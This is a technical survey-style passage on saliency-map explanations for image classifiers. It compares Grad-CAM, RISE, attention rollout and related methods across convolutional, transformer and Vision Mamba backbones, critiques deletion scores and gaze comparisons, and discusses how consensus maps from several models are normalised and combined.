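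### Frozen backbones and smooth maps

The agreement within each backbone is higher than it would be if the whole network had been retrained, because all ten heads received the same features from the same frozen backbone. Their Grad-CAM maps were therefore different weighted sums of the same feature maps, except that Re Depaolini and Hasson first removed, for each head, any feature maps whose absence improved its predictions on the test pictures. The correlation of 0.99 shows that the heads learned to use the backbone's features in similar ways, but two separately trained ResNets might still give different maps, as the results of Watson and colleagues suggest.

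The study therefore compares retraining a small head with replacing the entire backbone, including its pretraining. Some of the gap between the two would probably remain if each backbone were trained from scratch several times, but these figures don't show how much.

Smoothness also raises the Grad-CAM correlations. For maps made on a 7 by 7 grid, the correlation effectively compares only 49 values from each map. If two models respond to details ten pixels apart, their Grad-CAM maps may look almost identical, while fine-grained maps of the same details may not overlap at all. Correlations are therefore moderate with Grad-CAM but near zero with pixel masking partly because Grad-CAM maps are coarser.

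The six models are also not a strict Rashomon set, because they were not equally accurate. Their typical error, on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from 7.1 points for Barlow Twins to 9.9 for ResNet152. Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 (7.5) come closest to being equally accurate, but their Grad-CAM maps agreed only moderately. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that a model's success in predicting human judgements is weak evidence about which cues people use. They partly address this problem by combining the models into an ensemble.

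### Chest X-rays with two convolutional networks

In an earlier comparison, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) retrained InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 to detect pneumonia and compared their maps by Spearman correlation. Of the five mapping methods, Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps for the two architectures. Two versions of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, gave the least similar maps.

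The group's longer study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), added a second set of X-rays, showing pneumothorax (air around the lung). It used SSIM to compare maps between two separately trained InceptionV3 networks, and between InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. All the networks started from ImageNet weights. The table includes XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels.

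| Method and data | Same architecture, trained twice | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.754 |
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.487 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.184 |

Changing the architecture lowered the similarity by 0.08 to 0.16 here, whereas changing the method from XRAI to SmoothGrad lowered it by more than 0.5. For pneumonia, all eight methods produced more similar maps within one architecture than between two, but for pneumothorax, two versions of SmoothGrad produced more similar maps between architectures.

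Much of the disagreement between maps from different backbones also appeared between two copies of the same architecture when each was retrained on the task. The authenticity study did not allow this comparison. However, both X-ray backbones are convolutional networks, so a transformer might have differed more.

High similarity between maps is not necessarily a good sign. XRAI's maps stayed fairly similar even after the researchers replaced all of a network's learned weights with random ones, which suggests that the maps partly follow the regions of the X-ray regardless of the network.

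Which method looks most stable may depend on the similarity measure. For pneumonia, Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps across architectures by Spearman correlation, while XRAI gave the most similar maps by SSIM. Arun and colleagues used an SSIM of 0.5 as the threshold between similar and dissimilar maps, but the example of the mostly blank maps shows that this threshold has no fixed meaning.

### A convolutional network, a transformer and Vision Mamba

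Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, extended the comparison to human gaze and to three very different backbones: ResNet-50, ViT-Base and Vision Mamba. Like ViT-Base, Vision Mamba cuts the image into patches, but it has no attention. It processes the patches in sequence, in both directions, and carries information from patch to patch in a state that it updates at each one.

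The researchers trained the models to recognise 200 bird species, sort chest X-rays into three diagnoses, and recognise facial expressions. They made the maps with Grad-CAM and two related methods for ResNet-50, the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues for the transformer, and MambaLRP, a version of relevance propagation, for Vision Mamba. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the models' maps on test pictures, using only the Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50.

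| Pair of models | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ViT | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 and Vision Mamba | 0.16 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| ViT and Vision Mamba | 0.16 | −0.00 | −0.03 |

The maps from ResNet-50 and the transformer agreed well on birds and faces, where one object dominates the picture, but poorly on X-rays, where no single object does. This may be one reason the authenticity study found weaker agreement, since signs that an image is artificial can appear anywhere in it.

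Vision Mamba's maps were nearly uncorrelated with both, even where the models were about equally accurate. On the bird pictures, Vision Mamba classified 84.3% correctly and ResNet-50 84.5%. But each backbone had its own mapping method, so the correlations reflect differences in both the backbone and the method. MambaLRP also produces negative values, which Stefani and colleagues set to zero before comparing the maps.

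### Agreement with human gaze

The same study compared the maps with gaze recordings from 25 non-experts viewing the birds, one radiologist viewing the X-rays, and 20 people freely viewing the faces. Agreement with gaze measures plausibility, not faithfulness, but it gives all the models a common reference. The next table shows the average Pearson correlation between each model's maps and gaze, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

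| Model and method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 (84.5%) | 0.15 (78.5%) | 0.68 (96.3%) |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.69 (84.5%) | 0.35 (78.5%) | 0.71 (96.3%) |
| ViT, all layers trained | 0.60 (87.6%) | 0.16 (81.3%) | 0.46 (97.9%) |
| ViT, frozen backbone | 0.57 (83.7%) | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.28 (70.2%) |
| Vision Mamba | 0.13 (84.3%) | −0.01 (63.6%) | −0.11 (97.2%) |

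For the X-rays, Vision Mamba's maps had almost no correlation with the radiologist's gaze but the highest Jensen–Shannon similarity to it. This measure rescales each map so that its values add up to 1 and compares the two as probability distributions. Vision Mamba scored 0.82, compared with 0.74 for ResNet-50 with Score-CAM and 0.48 for the fully trained transformer. Stefani and colleagues interpret this to mean that Vision Mamba's map highlights the right region but not with the right intensities within it.

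A simpler explanation is that gaze and the model's map are both spread widely over the picture. Suppose gaze is distributed over four regions as (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and the model's map as (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2). Their correlation is 0, but their Jensen–Shannon similarity is 0.985. An even map, which identifies no region, would score 0.993. A high score therefore does not show that Vision Mamba's map found the right part of the X-ray, and the model's low accuracy on X-rays is another reason to doubt that it did.

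The two versions of the transformer allow a more controlled comparison because they share an architecture, pretraining and mapping method. Stefani and colleagues trained all the layers of one version on the new task, but only the head and the CLS token of the other. Training all the layers raised accuracy and the correlation with gaze on all three sets of pictures, and accuracy rose most on faces.

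On X-rays, however, Jensen–Shannon similarity was higher with the frozen backbone, at 0.65 against 0.48 with full training. Stefani and colleagues concluded that freezing the backbone may make medical explanations more meaningful. But the correlation fell from 0.16 with full training to −0.04 with the frozen backbone. A more even map could also have produced the higher similarity by itself.

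## Does the difference lie in the model or in the way the map is made?

A comparison between ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM and Vision Mamba with MambaLRP changes the backbone and the mapping method at the same time, so it cannot show which one made the maps differ. To separate the two, researchers can apply one method to several backbones and several methods to one backbone. In a study of silicon wafers that did both, the method affected the maps' deletion scores far more than the backbone did. But this result depends on the images and on how the test removes pixels. Other evidence suggests that backbones also differ in how they use an image.

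Applying the same method to different backbones can be difficult. With Grad-CAM, for example, the programmer has to choose which patch tokens of a vision transformer take the place of a ResNet's last feature maps. A method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs avoids this problem.

### How RISE works

RISE is a method of this kind, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with the deletion and insertion scores. It blanks out random parts of an image thousands of times and records the model's output each time. Let f be the model's probability for a class, I the image, and M a random mask that is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it is blank. The importance of pixel λ is

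S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

This is the average output over all masks that leave the pixel visible. If each mask shows a pixel with probability p, a program can estimate it from N masks:

S(λ) ≈ (1/(pN)) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

The factor Mᵢ(λ) drops the masks that hide the pixel, and pN is the average number of masks that show it.

The fox classifier that relies on a printed caption gives "fox" a probability of 0.95 for the whole picture, 0.93 without the animal, 0.10 without the caption and, say, 0.05 without either. If p is 0.5, the caption's importance is the average of 0.95 and 0.93, which is 0.94. The animal's is the average of 0.95 and 0.10, which is 0.525. A part of the picture that made no difference would get the average of all four outputs, 0.5075. The animal's score is barely above this, so RISE correctly identifies the caption as the evidence.

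Hiding each pixel independently would produce images that look like noise, and small changes in such images can change a network's output sharply. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore drew random grids of 7 by 7 cells, enlarged them smoothly to image size and shifted them by a random distance. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, so each map requires thousands of runs of the model. Even with this many masks, some maps are noisy.

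On ImageNet photographs, RISE scored somewhat better than Grad-CAM. With ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 against Grad-CAM's 0.123, and an insertion score of 0.727 against 0.677. The difference was similar for VGG-16.

### Four backbones trained on wafer maps

A wafer map shows which chips on a silicon disc passed their tests and which failed. The failures can form a ring, a scratch or a cluster, and engineers use the pattern to trace faults in production. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* trained four backbones from scratch to sort wafer maps of 64 by 64 pixels into nine classes, one of them for wafers without a defect pattern. The backbones were DenseNet-121, a ResNet-18 with added modules (CBAM) that reweight its features, Swin-Tiny, and a ViT-Tiny with patches of 4 by 4 pixels.

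The researchers trained each backbone three times and tested it on 594 wafers in total. Attention rollout on the ViT had an average deletion score of 0.211, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.432 on Swin, 0.495 on the ResNet and 0.525 on DenseNet. The ViT's maps therefore appeared far more faithful, although the ViT was the least accurate of the four models.

The next table adds the controls. The deletion scores come from a single training run per backbone, so they differ slightly from the earlier averages. Balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, is averaged over three runs. The last column shows the deletion score when the program removes pixels in random order.

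| Backbone | Balanced accuracy (%) | Grad-CAM | Rollout | RISE | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with CBAM | 90.1 | 0.486 | | 0.091 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.1 | 0.544 | | 0.130 | 0.508 |
| Swin-Tiny | 82.2 | 0.440 | | 0.096 | 0.475 |
| ViT-Tiny | 79.9 | 0.492 | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.480 |

When all four backbones use the same method, either Grad-CAM or RISE, the ViT's large advantage disappears. Switching backbones changes the score by about 0.10 at most, while switching from Grad-CAM to RISE on the same backbone changes it by 0.34 or more. The backbones also score similarly when pixels are removed in random order, so the ViT was not simply more sensitive to missing pixels. Its lower accuracy doesn't explain the result either, because on the 140 wafers that all four models classified correctly, rollout on the ViT scored 0.216 and Grad-CAM on the others scored 0.452 to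 0.554.

The four models could have similar RISE scores and still have used different evidence, because a deletion score tests each map against its own model. If the ResNet recognised a ring of failures by its left half and the ViT by its right half, RISE could find the correct half for each, and both maps would score well. Checking whether the evidence differed would require comparing the RISE maps with each other, as Re Depaolini and Hasson did with their pixel-masking maps, but the wafer study did not do this.

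The ViT's near-random Grad-CAM score may come from the way the map was made. The researchers applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer. Since the classification head uses only the CLS token, the patch tokens that leave this layer cannot affect the class score, and their gradients are zero. If the software used the tokens at that point, the map had to be blank, as it is in the paper's one example. Deleting pixels according to a blank map amounts to deleting them in an arbitrary order, which would explain the score. Chapagai and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the tokens before the last attention layer.

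The paper uses this score to estimate that about 42% of rollout's advantage over Grad-CAM comes from reading the attention matrices directly, and about 52% from combining all 12 layers. The 42% figure is doubtful if the Grad-CAM map was blank. The 52% figure is more reliable because it comes from comparing rollout with the ViT's last-layer attention, which scored 0.367.

### Blobs that stay in one corner

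The ResNet and the DenseNet had the same balanced accuracy, but their Grad-CAM maps rarely agreed. The ResNet's map had nearly the same blob in the upper left for all nine classes, while the DenseNet's blob was usually in the lower left or lower right. Neither map followed the shape of the defect. The rank correlation between the maps and the failed chips averaged 0.037 for the ResNet and 0.015 for the DenseNet, compared with 0.318 for rollout on the ViT.

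The small images probably explain much of this. Swin shrinks its grid to one thirty-second of the image's width and height, which leaves 2 by 2 cells for a 64-by-64-pixel wafer image. The paper gives this grid size only for Swin, but ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 normally shrink their grids by the same factor, and the paper's parameter counts match the standard versions of both. If they kept the usual strides, their Grad-CAM maps also had only four cells. Such a map can favour one corner but is too coarse to show the shape of a ring or a scratch.

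A blob can also appear in a corner that did not contain the evidence. In a standard ResNet-18, each cell of the last grid has a receptive field of 435 by 435 pixels, so each of the four cells can respond to the whole wafer. Training could therefore make the upper-left cell contribute most to the class score even when the failed chips are elsewhere.

The paper takes the fixed blobs as a sign that Grad-CAM mostly reflects a network's learned filters rather than its input. That may be true here, but a four-cell map is a poor basis for judging Grad-CAM in general. RISE located the important pixels well on the same wafers using masks of 8 by 8 cells, so a moderately coarse map is good enough for this task.

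### Blanking pixels or blurring them

The ranking of the four backbones also depends on what replaces a deleted pixel. In the main test, the program set deleted pixels to zero, the value that marks the area outside the wafer. The researchers then repeated the test with pixels from a blurred copy of the image:

| Backbone and method | Deletion score, blanked | Deletion score, blurred |
|---|---|---|
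| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

ViT falls from first place to third, and the ResNet rises from third to first. The maps and models are the same in both columns.

The paper suggests that blurring leaves traces of a compact defect. If a map correctly marks a small cluster of failed chips, the blurred replacement still contains a smudge where the cluster was, and the model may recognise it. This would penalise precise maps the most.

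Another possible reason lies in the models, not the maps. Once the program has replaced every pixel, the picture is the same whatever order it followed, so the end of the curve depends only on the model. Suppose the ViT still gives a fully blurred wafer a probability of 0.65, and the ResNet gives it 0.40. The ViT would then tend to score worse even with an equally good map. Blurring the pixels in random order would show how much of the change comes from this effect, but the study includes random order only for blanked pixels.

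Blanking also has problems, because it produces wafers unlike any in the training data and affects the classes differently. For wafers without a defect pattern, deletion scores were between 0.59 and 0.87, presumably because a blank wafer has no defects either.

RISE may also have an advantage in the main test because it finds important pixels by blanking parts of the image, and the test then blanks those pixels. If blanking disrupts a model's predictions in some unnatural way, RISE will mark the places where this happens and get a better deletion score for it. This concern is weaker for the ImageNet results of Petsiuk and colleagues, since their insertion test started from a blurred image and RISE still did better than Grad-CAM. On the wafers, both tests used zeros for the blanked pixels, and the researchers did not test RISE with blurring.

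### Photographs of damaged objects

The researchers repeated the audit on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of intact and damaged materials and objects, such as leather, carpets and metal nuts. Here the backbones started from ImageNet weights and only had to decide whether an object was defective. The collection includes outlines of the defects, so the table also gives the overlap between each map and the outline. "Own method" means rollout for the ViT and Grad-CAM for the other backbones.

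| Backbone | Deletion, own method | Deletion, RISE | Overlap, own method | Overlap, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with CBAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 | 0.206 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 | 0.116 |

Almost all of these results differ from the wafer results. RISE no longer gives the backbones similar scores, and for three of them it scores worse than Grad-CAM. Rollout on the ViT has the best overlap with the defects but the worst deletion score of the four backbones' own methods. The paper concludes that the ViT's attention covers the defect but does not rank the pixels by their importance to the decision. It attributes the failure of RISE to differences between the pretrained backbones.

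The task may provide a simpler explanation. Blanking part of a photograph of a metal nut creates what looks like damage, so a model trained to detect defects may remain confident however much of the picture is blank. RISE would then get nearly the same output for every mask and produce a map that is mostly noise. The RISE insertion scores fit this explanation. They ranged from 0.792 to 0.937, which means the models already predicted a defect with fairly high confidence when most of the picture was still blank. For DenseNet, the deletion and insertion scores were almost identical, at 0.938 and 0.937.

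It would also explain why the ViT's map combined the best overlap with a poor deletion score. Removing only the scratch would leave a blank area in the shape of a scratch. For all four backbones, the map with the greater overlap had the worse deletion score. Four pairs are too few to confirm this, and the study used only one training run per backbone. Filling the defect with undamaged material from the same object would be a better test.

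The overlap figures are rough too. The researchers marked the brighter half of each map, then divided the area it shared with the defect by the total area the two covered. Even a perfect map of a defect that fills 5% of the picture would score only 0.10, because the marked half would be ten times the size of the defect.

### What remains of the native-readout hypothesis

The wafer researchers wanted to test what they call the native-readout hypothesis, the idea that, for a given way of removing pixels, a map is more faithful if its calculation is closer to the one the model uses to reach its decision. They regard rollout on a ViT as close because it uses the attention matrices through which information reaches the CLS token, and Grad-CAM as more distant because it reconstructs importance from gradients.

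This way of measuring distance is questionable. In a ResNet with the pooled ending, Grad-CAM shows exactly what each cell added to the class score, whereas rollout does not use the head at all. By that standard Grad-CAM is much closer to the decision, yet on wafers its deletion score was no better than that of a random order. The deletion score depends on finding the right pixels, and Grad-CAM's four cells are too large to locate them, even though their contributions are exact.

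The paper presents the hypothesis as a guide to which methods suit which models, not a guarantee of the best map. Its most useful point is that the choice of method should depend on how the head gets its information, not on whether the backbone is a transformer. Swin is a transformer, but its head averages a grid of features, as a ResNet's does, so one can apply Grad-CAM to it directly. On wafers, however, Grad-CAM on Swin scored 0.440, only slightly better than the 0.475 for random order.

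Grad-CAM did even worse on Swin in an earlier comparison. In *The Weighting Game*, Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) retrained the last layer of four ImageNet backbones to recognise objects in everyday scenes, then made maps with several methods. They measured the percentage of each map's total value that lay within a slightly enlarged outline of the named object. The table gives the results for five methods.

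| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/32 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 14.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 30.5 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 20.4 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 13.2 |
| Layer-CAM | 20.3 | 22.3 | 30.6 | 22.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.1 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 22.2 |

Layer-CAM, like HiResCAM, gives each location its own weight instead of averaging the gradients. It has the best result on both transformers and the worst on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 therefore appears to concentrate on objects more than the ViT does when the maps come from Grad-CAM, but less when they come from Layer-CAM. Using the same method for every backbone doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the method may suit one backbone better than another.

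Raatikainen and Rahtu suggest that ResNet-50's maps are more spread out because its late convolutional layers have low resolution. But at their input size of 224 pixels, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 both have grids of 7 by 7 cells, so resolution cannot explain the difference between them. The percentages measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

The results therefore support only a weak form of the hypothesis. A mapping method has to fit the way a model passes information to its head, and a poor fit can ruin the map. But the results do not support ranking methods by how directly they read a model's internal values. A deletion score applies to a particular combination of model, method, kind of image and way of removing pixels.

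### Evidence that backbones use images differently

Some differences between convolutional networks and transformers persist across many mapping methods. Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional network), ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, with five collections of images and both labelled and unlabelled pretraining. Their score, COSE, combines two requirements. A map should stay the same when a change to the picture, such as a flip or a change in brightness, does not affect the predicted class. It should change when the prediction changes. Each requirement has its own score, and COSE is their harmonic mean:

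COSE = 2 · consistency · sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so a map that never changes gets 0. On average, the transformers' maps scored higher on COSE with all seven methods, mainly because they changed more when the prediction changed. Since the methods included LIME, which uses only inputs and outputs, the difference is unlikely to come from one method's choice of layer. Daroya and colleagues suspect that the transformers' global view of the image is responsible. COSE does not test whether the highlighted pixels affected the output, so the scores are evidence that the maps behave differently, but only indirect evidence about what the models used.

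More direct evidence comes from hiding combinations of patches. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) distinguishes compositional networks from disjunctive ones. A compositional network bases its decision on many patches together, so hiding a few of them lowers its confidence but may not change its answer. A disjunctive network can reach its decision from any one of several small groups of patches.

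These tendencies depend on normalization and training as well as on convolution and attention. According to the paper, batch normalization, which is common in convolutional networks, makes a network significantly less compositional than the layer normalization common in transformers does. Training a transformer to imitate the outputs of a convolutional network, a technique called distillation, makes the transformer more disjunctive.

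A heat map may not reveal such a difference. Suppose two models recognise a fox by its ears and tail, and ignore the background:

| Visible parts | Probability, compositional model | Probability, disjunctive model |
|---|---|---|
| Ears and tail | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the ears or only the tail | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With p at 0.5, RISE gives the ears and the tail 0.7 each and the background 0.5 for the compositional model. For the disjunctive model, it gives them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. After the usual rescaling, the two maps are identical, with the ears and tail at 1 and the background at 0. The models use the same parts of the image but combine them differently, and a map with one number per region cannot show how they combine them.

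The deletion scores do differ. If each of the three parts fills a third of the picture, removing the ears, the tail and then the background gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 for the compositional model, and a score of 0.37. For the disjunctive model, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is 0.50. No other order would give either model a lower score. A backbone can therefore have a worse deletion score than another even when both maps are as good as they can be, so deletion scores are safer for comparing methods on one model than for comparing models.

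### How training changes the map

Training can change the maps of a single architecture considerably, even when accuracy stays the same. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to recognise 200 bird species, also using boxes drawn around the birds. They added a small gate that gives each cell of the last grid a value between 0 and 1, and trained it to give high values inside the box and low values outside it. The head classified the picture from the cells multiplied by these values.

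The Grad-CAM maps changed even though the training never used them. The localization score, which measures how well boxes drawn from the maps match the boxes around the birds, rose from 0.584 to 0.715. Accuracy barely changed, from 74.9% to 74.8%. On photographs of dogs, the localization score rose from 0.757 to 0.832.

Liang and colleagues then varied the training on the bird pictures to find out where the gain came from:

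| Training | Localization score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.584 |
| Frozen backbone, only gate and head trained | 0.597 |
| Everything trained, each picture with another picture's box | 0.619 |
| Everything trained, but the head ignores the gate | 0.683 |
| Everything trained, head uses the gate | 0.715 |

Training only the gate and the head produced about a tenth of the gain. Most of the gain required changing the backbone's features, and about three quarters of it appeared even when the gate did not affect the classification. The head's small effect may be specific to this kind of training, because the sigmoid head that Oh and Noh added to an unchanged ResNet-50 altered the maps considerably.

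A further test asked whether the improved map reflected the model or the read-out. The gate's value in each cell depends on the features there, so the gradient of the class score partly runs through the gate. Let wₖ be the head's weights for class k and v the gate's weights, which are the same for every class and image. For ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM weights are

αₖ = μ wₖ + βₖ v

where μ and βₖ are numbers that depend on the image. The second term adds a copy of the gate's own pattern to the map. Because the gate had learned to match the boxes, this alone could make the map fit the birds better, even if the class weights and features had not improved at all.

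Liang and colleagues therefore recomputed the maps without the gradient through the gate, leaving the model and its predictions unchanged. For ResNet-50, the score fell only from 0.715 to 0.712, so the improvement came from changes that training had made to the features. Most of the gain also remained for DenseNet-121 on two collections of chest X-rays. But it disappeared for Swin-T, where the apparent improvement depended on how Grad-CAM handles the gate.

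Even for ResNet-50, a better match with the boxes does not prove that the map is more faithful. The head receives each cell after the gate has scaled it, but Grad-CAM averages the gate's effect over the whole grid. If the gate is 0.9 on the bird and 0.1 on a branch, the branch contributes much less to the class score than the map indicates. HiResCAM would keep the gate's value at each cell and show this difference.

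## How are maps from several backbones combined, and what has that achieved?

When several backbones give different maps of the same image, researchers often merge the maps into one consensus map. In the largest test so far, consensus maps matched the outlines of birds better than any single network's maps did. That makes them more plausible, but it doesn't show that they are more faithful.

### From several maps to one

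The first step is to choose models that all predict the same class for the image, because a "fox" map and a "dog" map explain different scores. Models with different designs and pretraining are the most useful, since near-copies of one network probably share its errors.

The next step is to choose one mapping method that works on all the models. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* points out that Grad-CAM and attention rollout measure mathematically different things, so an average of the two would be hard to interpret. But using one method is not always possible. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of mapping methods on convolutional networks and transformers, left out a standard version of layer-wise relevance propagation because it does not run on modern transformers. Grad-CAM++ ran but became unstable in networks with dense global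 attention, and its map was almost empty in one example from such a network, MaxViT-S.

Grad-CAM also requires choosing a suitable layer in each network, whereas LIME and RISE do not. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) used the normalisation layer after the last encoder block for its vision transformers. If the head uses only the CLS token, that layer gives a blank map, which is probably what happened with the ViT in the wafer study.

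The maps then need a common grid. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a ResNet-50 map has 7 by 7 cells and a ViT-B/16 map has 14 by 14. Software usually enlarges both maps to the size of the image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* traced the square blocks in some class activation maps to a 7 by 7 grid enlarged 32 times, and an average of the maps would also contain these blocks. Shrinking the finer map to 7 by 7 cells avoids a false impression of detail but loses some real detail.

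A program then normalises the maps to a common scale and combines them region by region, usually by averaging. It should also record how much the maps differ in each region.

### How normalisation changes the result

Suppose an image has three regions, and two models give the raw maps (10, 2, 0) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The most common way to normalise a map is to subtract its smallest value and divide by its range, so that the values run from 0 to 1. The table compares several ways of combining the two maps.

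| Map or combination | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw | 10 | 2 | 0 | Region 1 |
| Model B, raw | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Region 2 |
| Average of the raw maps | 5.05 | 1.25 | 0.2 | Region 1 |
| Model A, scaled to 0–1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Region 1 |
| Model B, scaled to 0–1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | Region 2 |
| Average of the scaled maps | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.375 | Region 2 |
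| Product of the scaled maps | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | Region 2 |
| Average rank (1 is highest) | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Region 2 |
| Average after dividing each map by its sum | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.2 | Region 1 |

The average of the raw maps follows model A because that model's values are larger. After scaling, region 2 comes first, as it does when only the ranks count. Multiplying the scaled maps leaves only region 2, because a zero in either map removes a region, however high its value in the other. But dividing each map by its sum, which also puts the maps on a common scale, makes region 1 the most important again. The choice of normalisation therefore affects how much each model counts and can change which region the consensus map highlights.

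Scaling to 0–1 also gives full weight to a map that is almost flat. The map (0.500, 0.501, 0.502) becomes (0, 0.5, 1), so differences that may be noise count as much as large differences in another model's map. In the wafer audit, the ResNet's Grad-CAM map for one defect was almost uniformly dark, and scaling would have stretched any faint pattern in it to the full range. Dividing by the sum avoids this, because a nearly flat map then adds almost the same amount to every region.

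### What the spread between maps means

An average can hide disagreement between models. In the example, region 1 has an average of 0.5 because one model gives it 1 and the other gives it 0. If both models gave it 0.5, the average would be the same, but the standard deviation would be 0 instead of 0.5. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) describes an earlier method that displays both the mean and the variance over an ensemble, so that viewers can see which regions are important for all of the models and which for only some.

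*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) uses the variance of each pixel's importance across an ensemble to show which pixels make the prediction uncertain. This works only if the mapping method is linear in the prediction and each map's values add up to a fixed total, such as the prediction itself. Grad-CAM meets neither condition once the software has removed negative values and rescaled the map, so the spread of these maps can't be interpreted as the models' uncertainty about the class. It shows where the maps differ, but the cause could be the evidence, the read-out or the architecture.

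### Which combining rule works best?

Most tests of rules for combining maps use maps that different methods made for a single model. This is simpler than combining maps from several backbones, because researchers can use deletion and insertion scores to check whether the combined map fits that one model.

*Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) merged maps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, RISE and SmoothGrad, for a ResNet-18. Without normalisation, the method with the largest values dominated the average. Scaling each map to 0–1 gave the best insertion score, while dividing it by the sum of its absolute values or by its Euclidean length gave the best deletion score. Subtracting each map's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gave the best compromise between the two scores.

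The next table shows their results for three combining rules on ImageNet photographs and on German traffic signs.

| Rule | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Insertion, signs | Deletion, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.3808 | 0.0296 | 0.6740 | 0.0667 |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | 0.3896 | 0.0298 | 0.6798 | 0.0657 |
| Lower quartile | 0.3713 | 0.0295 | 0.6720 | 0.0675 |

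Subtracting half the standard deviation lowers the importance of regions where the maps disagree, and it slightly improved three of the four scores. The plain average already had a better insertion score on ImageNet than any of the seven maps, and its deletion score was close to the best. Adding more maps did not always help. When Mahlau and Nolde added the maps from best to worst, the fourth, fifth and seventh each lowered the insertion score, and the deletion score was best with only two maps.

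Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, merged maps from twelve methods, also for a ResNet-18, and found that the best merging rule depended on the evaluation measure. They warn that subtracting a map's mean can reverse the sign of its values. In the example, region 2 has a raw value of 2 in model A's map, which counts as evidence for the class. Because the map's mean is 4, standardising changes this value to −0.46, which looks like evidence against the class.

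An average can also be worse than the best map in it. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, masked the 20 most important squares of each image, about 8% of its area. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the average of ten methods scored 0.37 and the best single method scored 0.34 (lower is better). Voting by rank beat the best method, but only after they had selected the maps that suited the voting rule. Averaging may still be reasonable when someone does not know in advance which method is best.

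### The cross-model consensus study

*Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) is the founding study of consensus maps from many networks. The researchers formed two "committees" of convolutional networks, one of 81 trained on ImageNet and another of 85 that they had trained further to recognise 200 bird species.

Li and colleagues made the maps with LIME, which scores superpixels (small regions of similar pixels), and with SmoothGrad, which scores single pixels. They included only networks that take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so that LIME's superpixels were the same for every network.

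Let Lⱼₖ be the importance that the map of network j gives to superpixel or pixel k, and m the number of networks. The consensus value cₖ is

LIME: cₖ = (1/m) Σⱼ Lⱼₖ² / ‖Lⱼ‖

SmoothGrad: cₖ = (1/m) Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ − min Lⱼ) / (max Lⱼ − min Lⱼ)

The SmoothGrad formula averages maps scaled to 0–1. In the LIME formula, by contrast, doubling all of a network's values quadruples the numerator and doubles the denominator, so the network's influence on the consensus doubles. In the earlier example, the LIME formula gives (4.91, 0.39, 0.12), which follows model A almost as closely as the raw average does. Li and colleagues note that LIME maps vary much more in scale than SmoothGrad maps. Squaring also removes the sign, so a superpixel that lowers the class probability counts as much as one that raises it.

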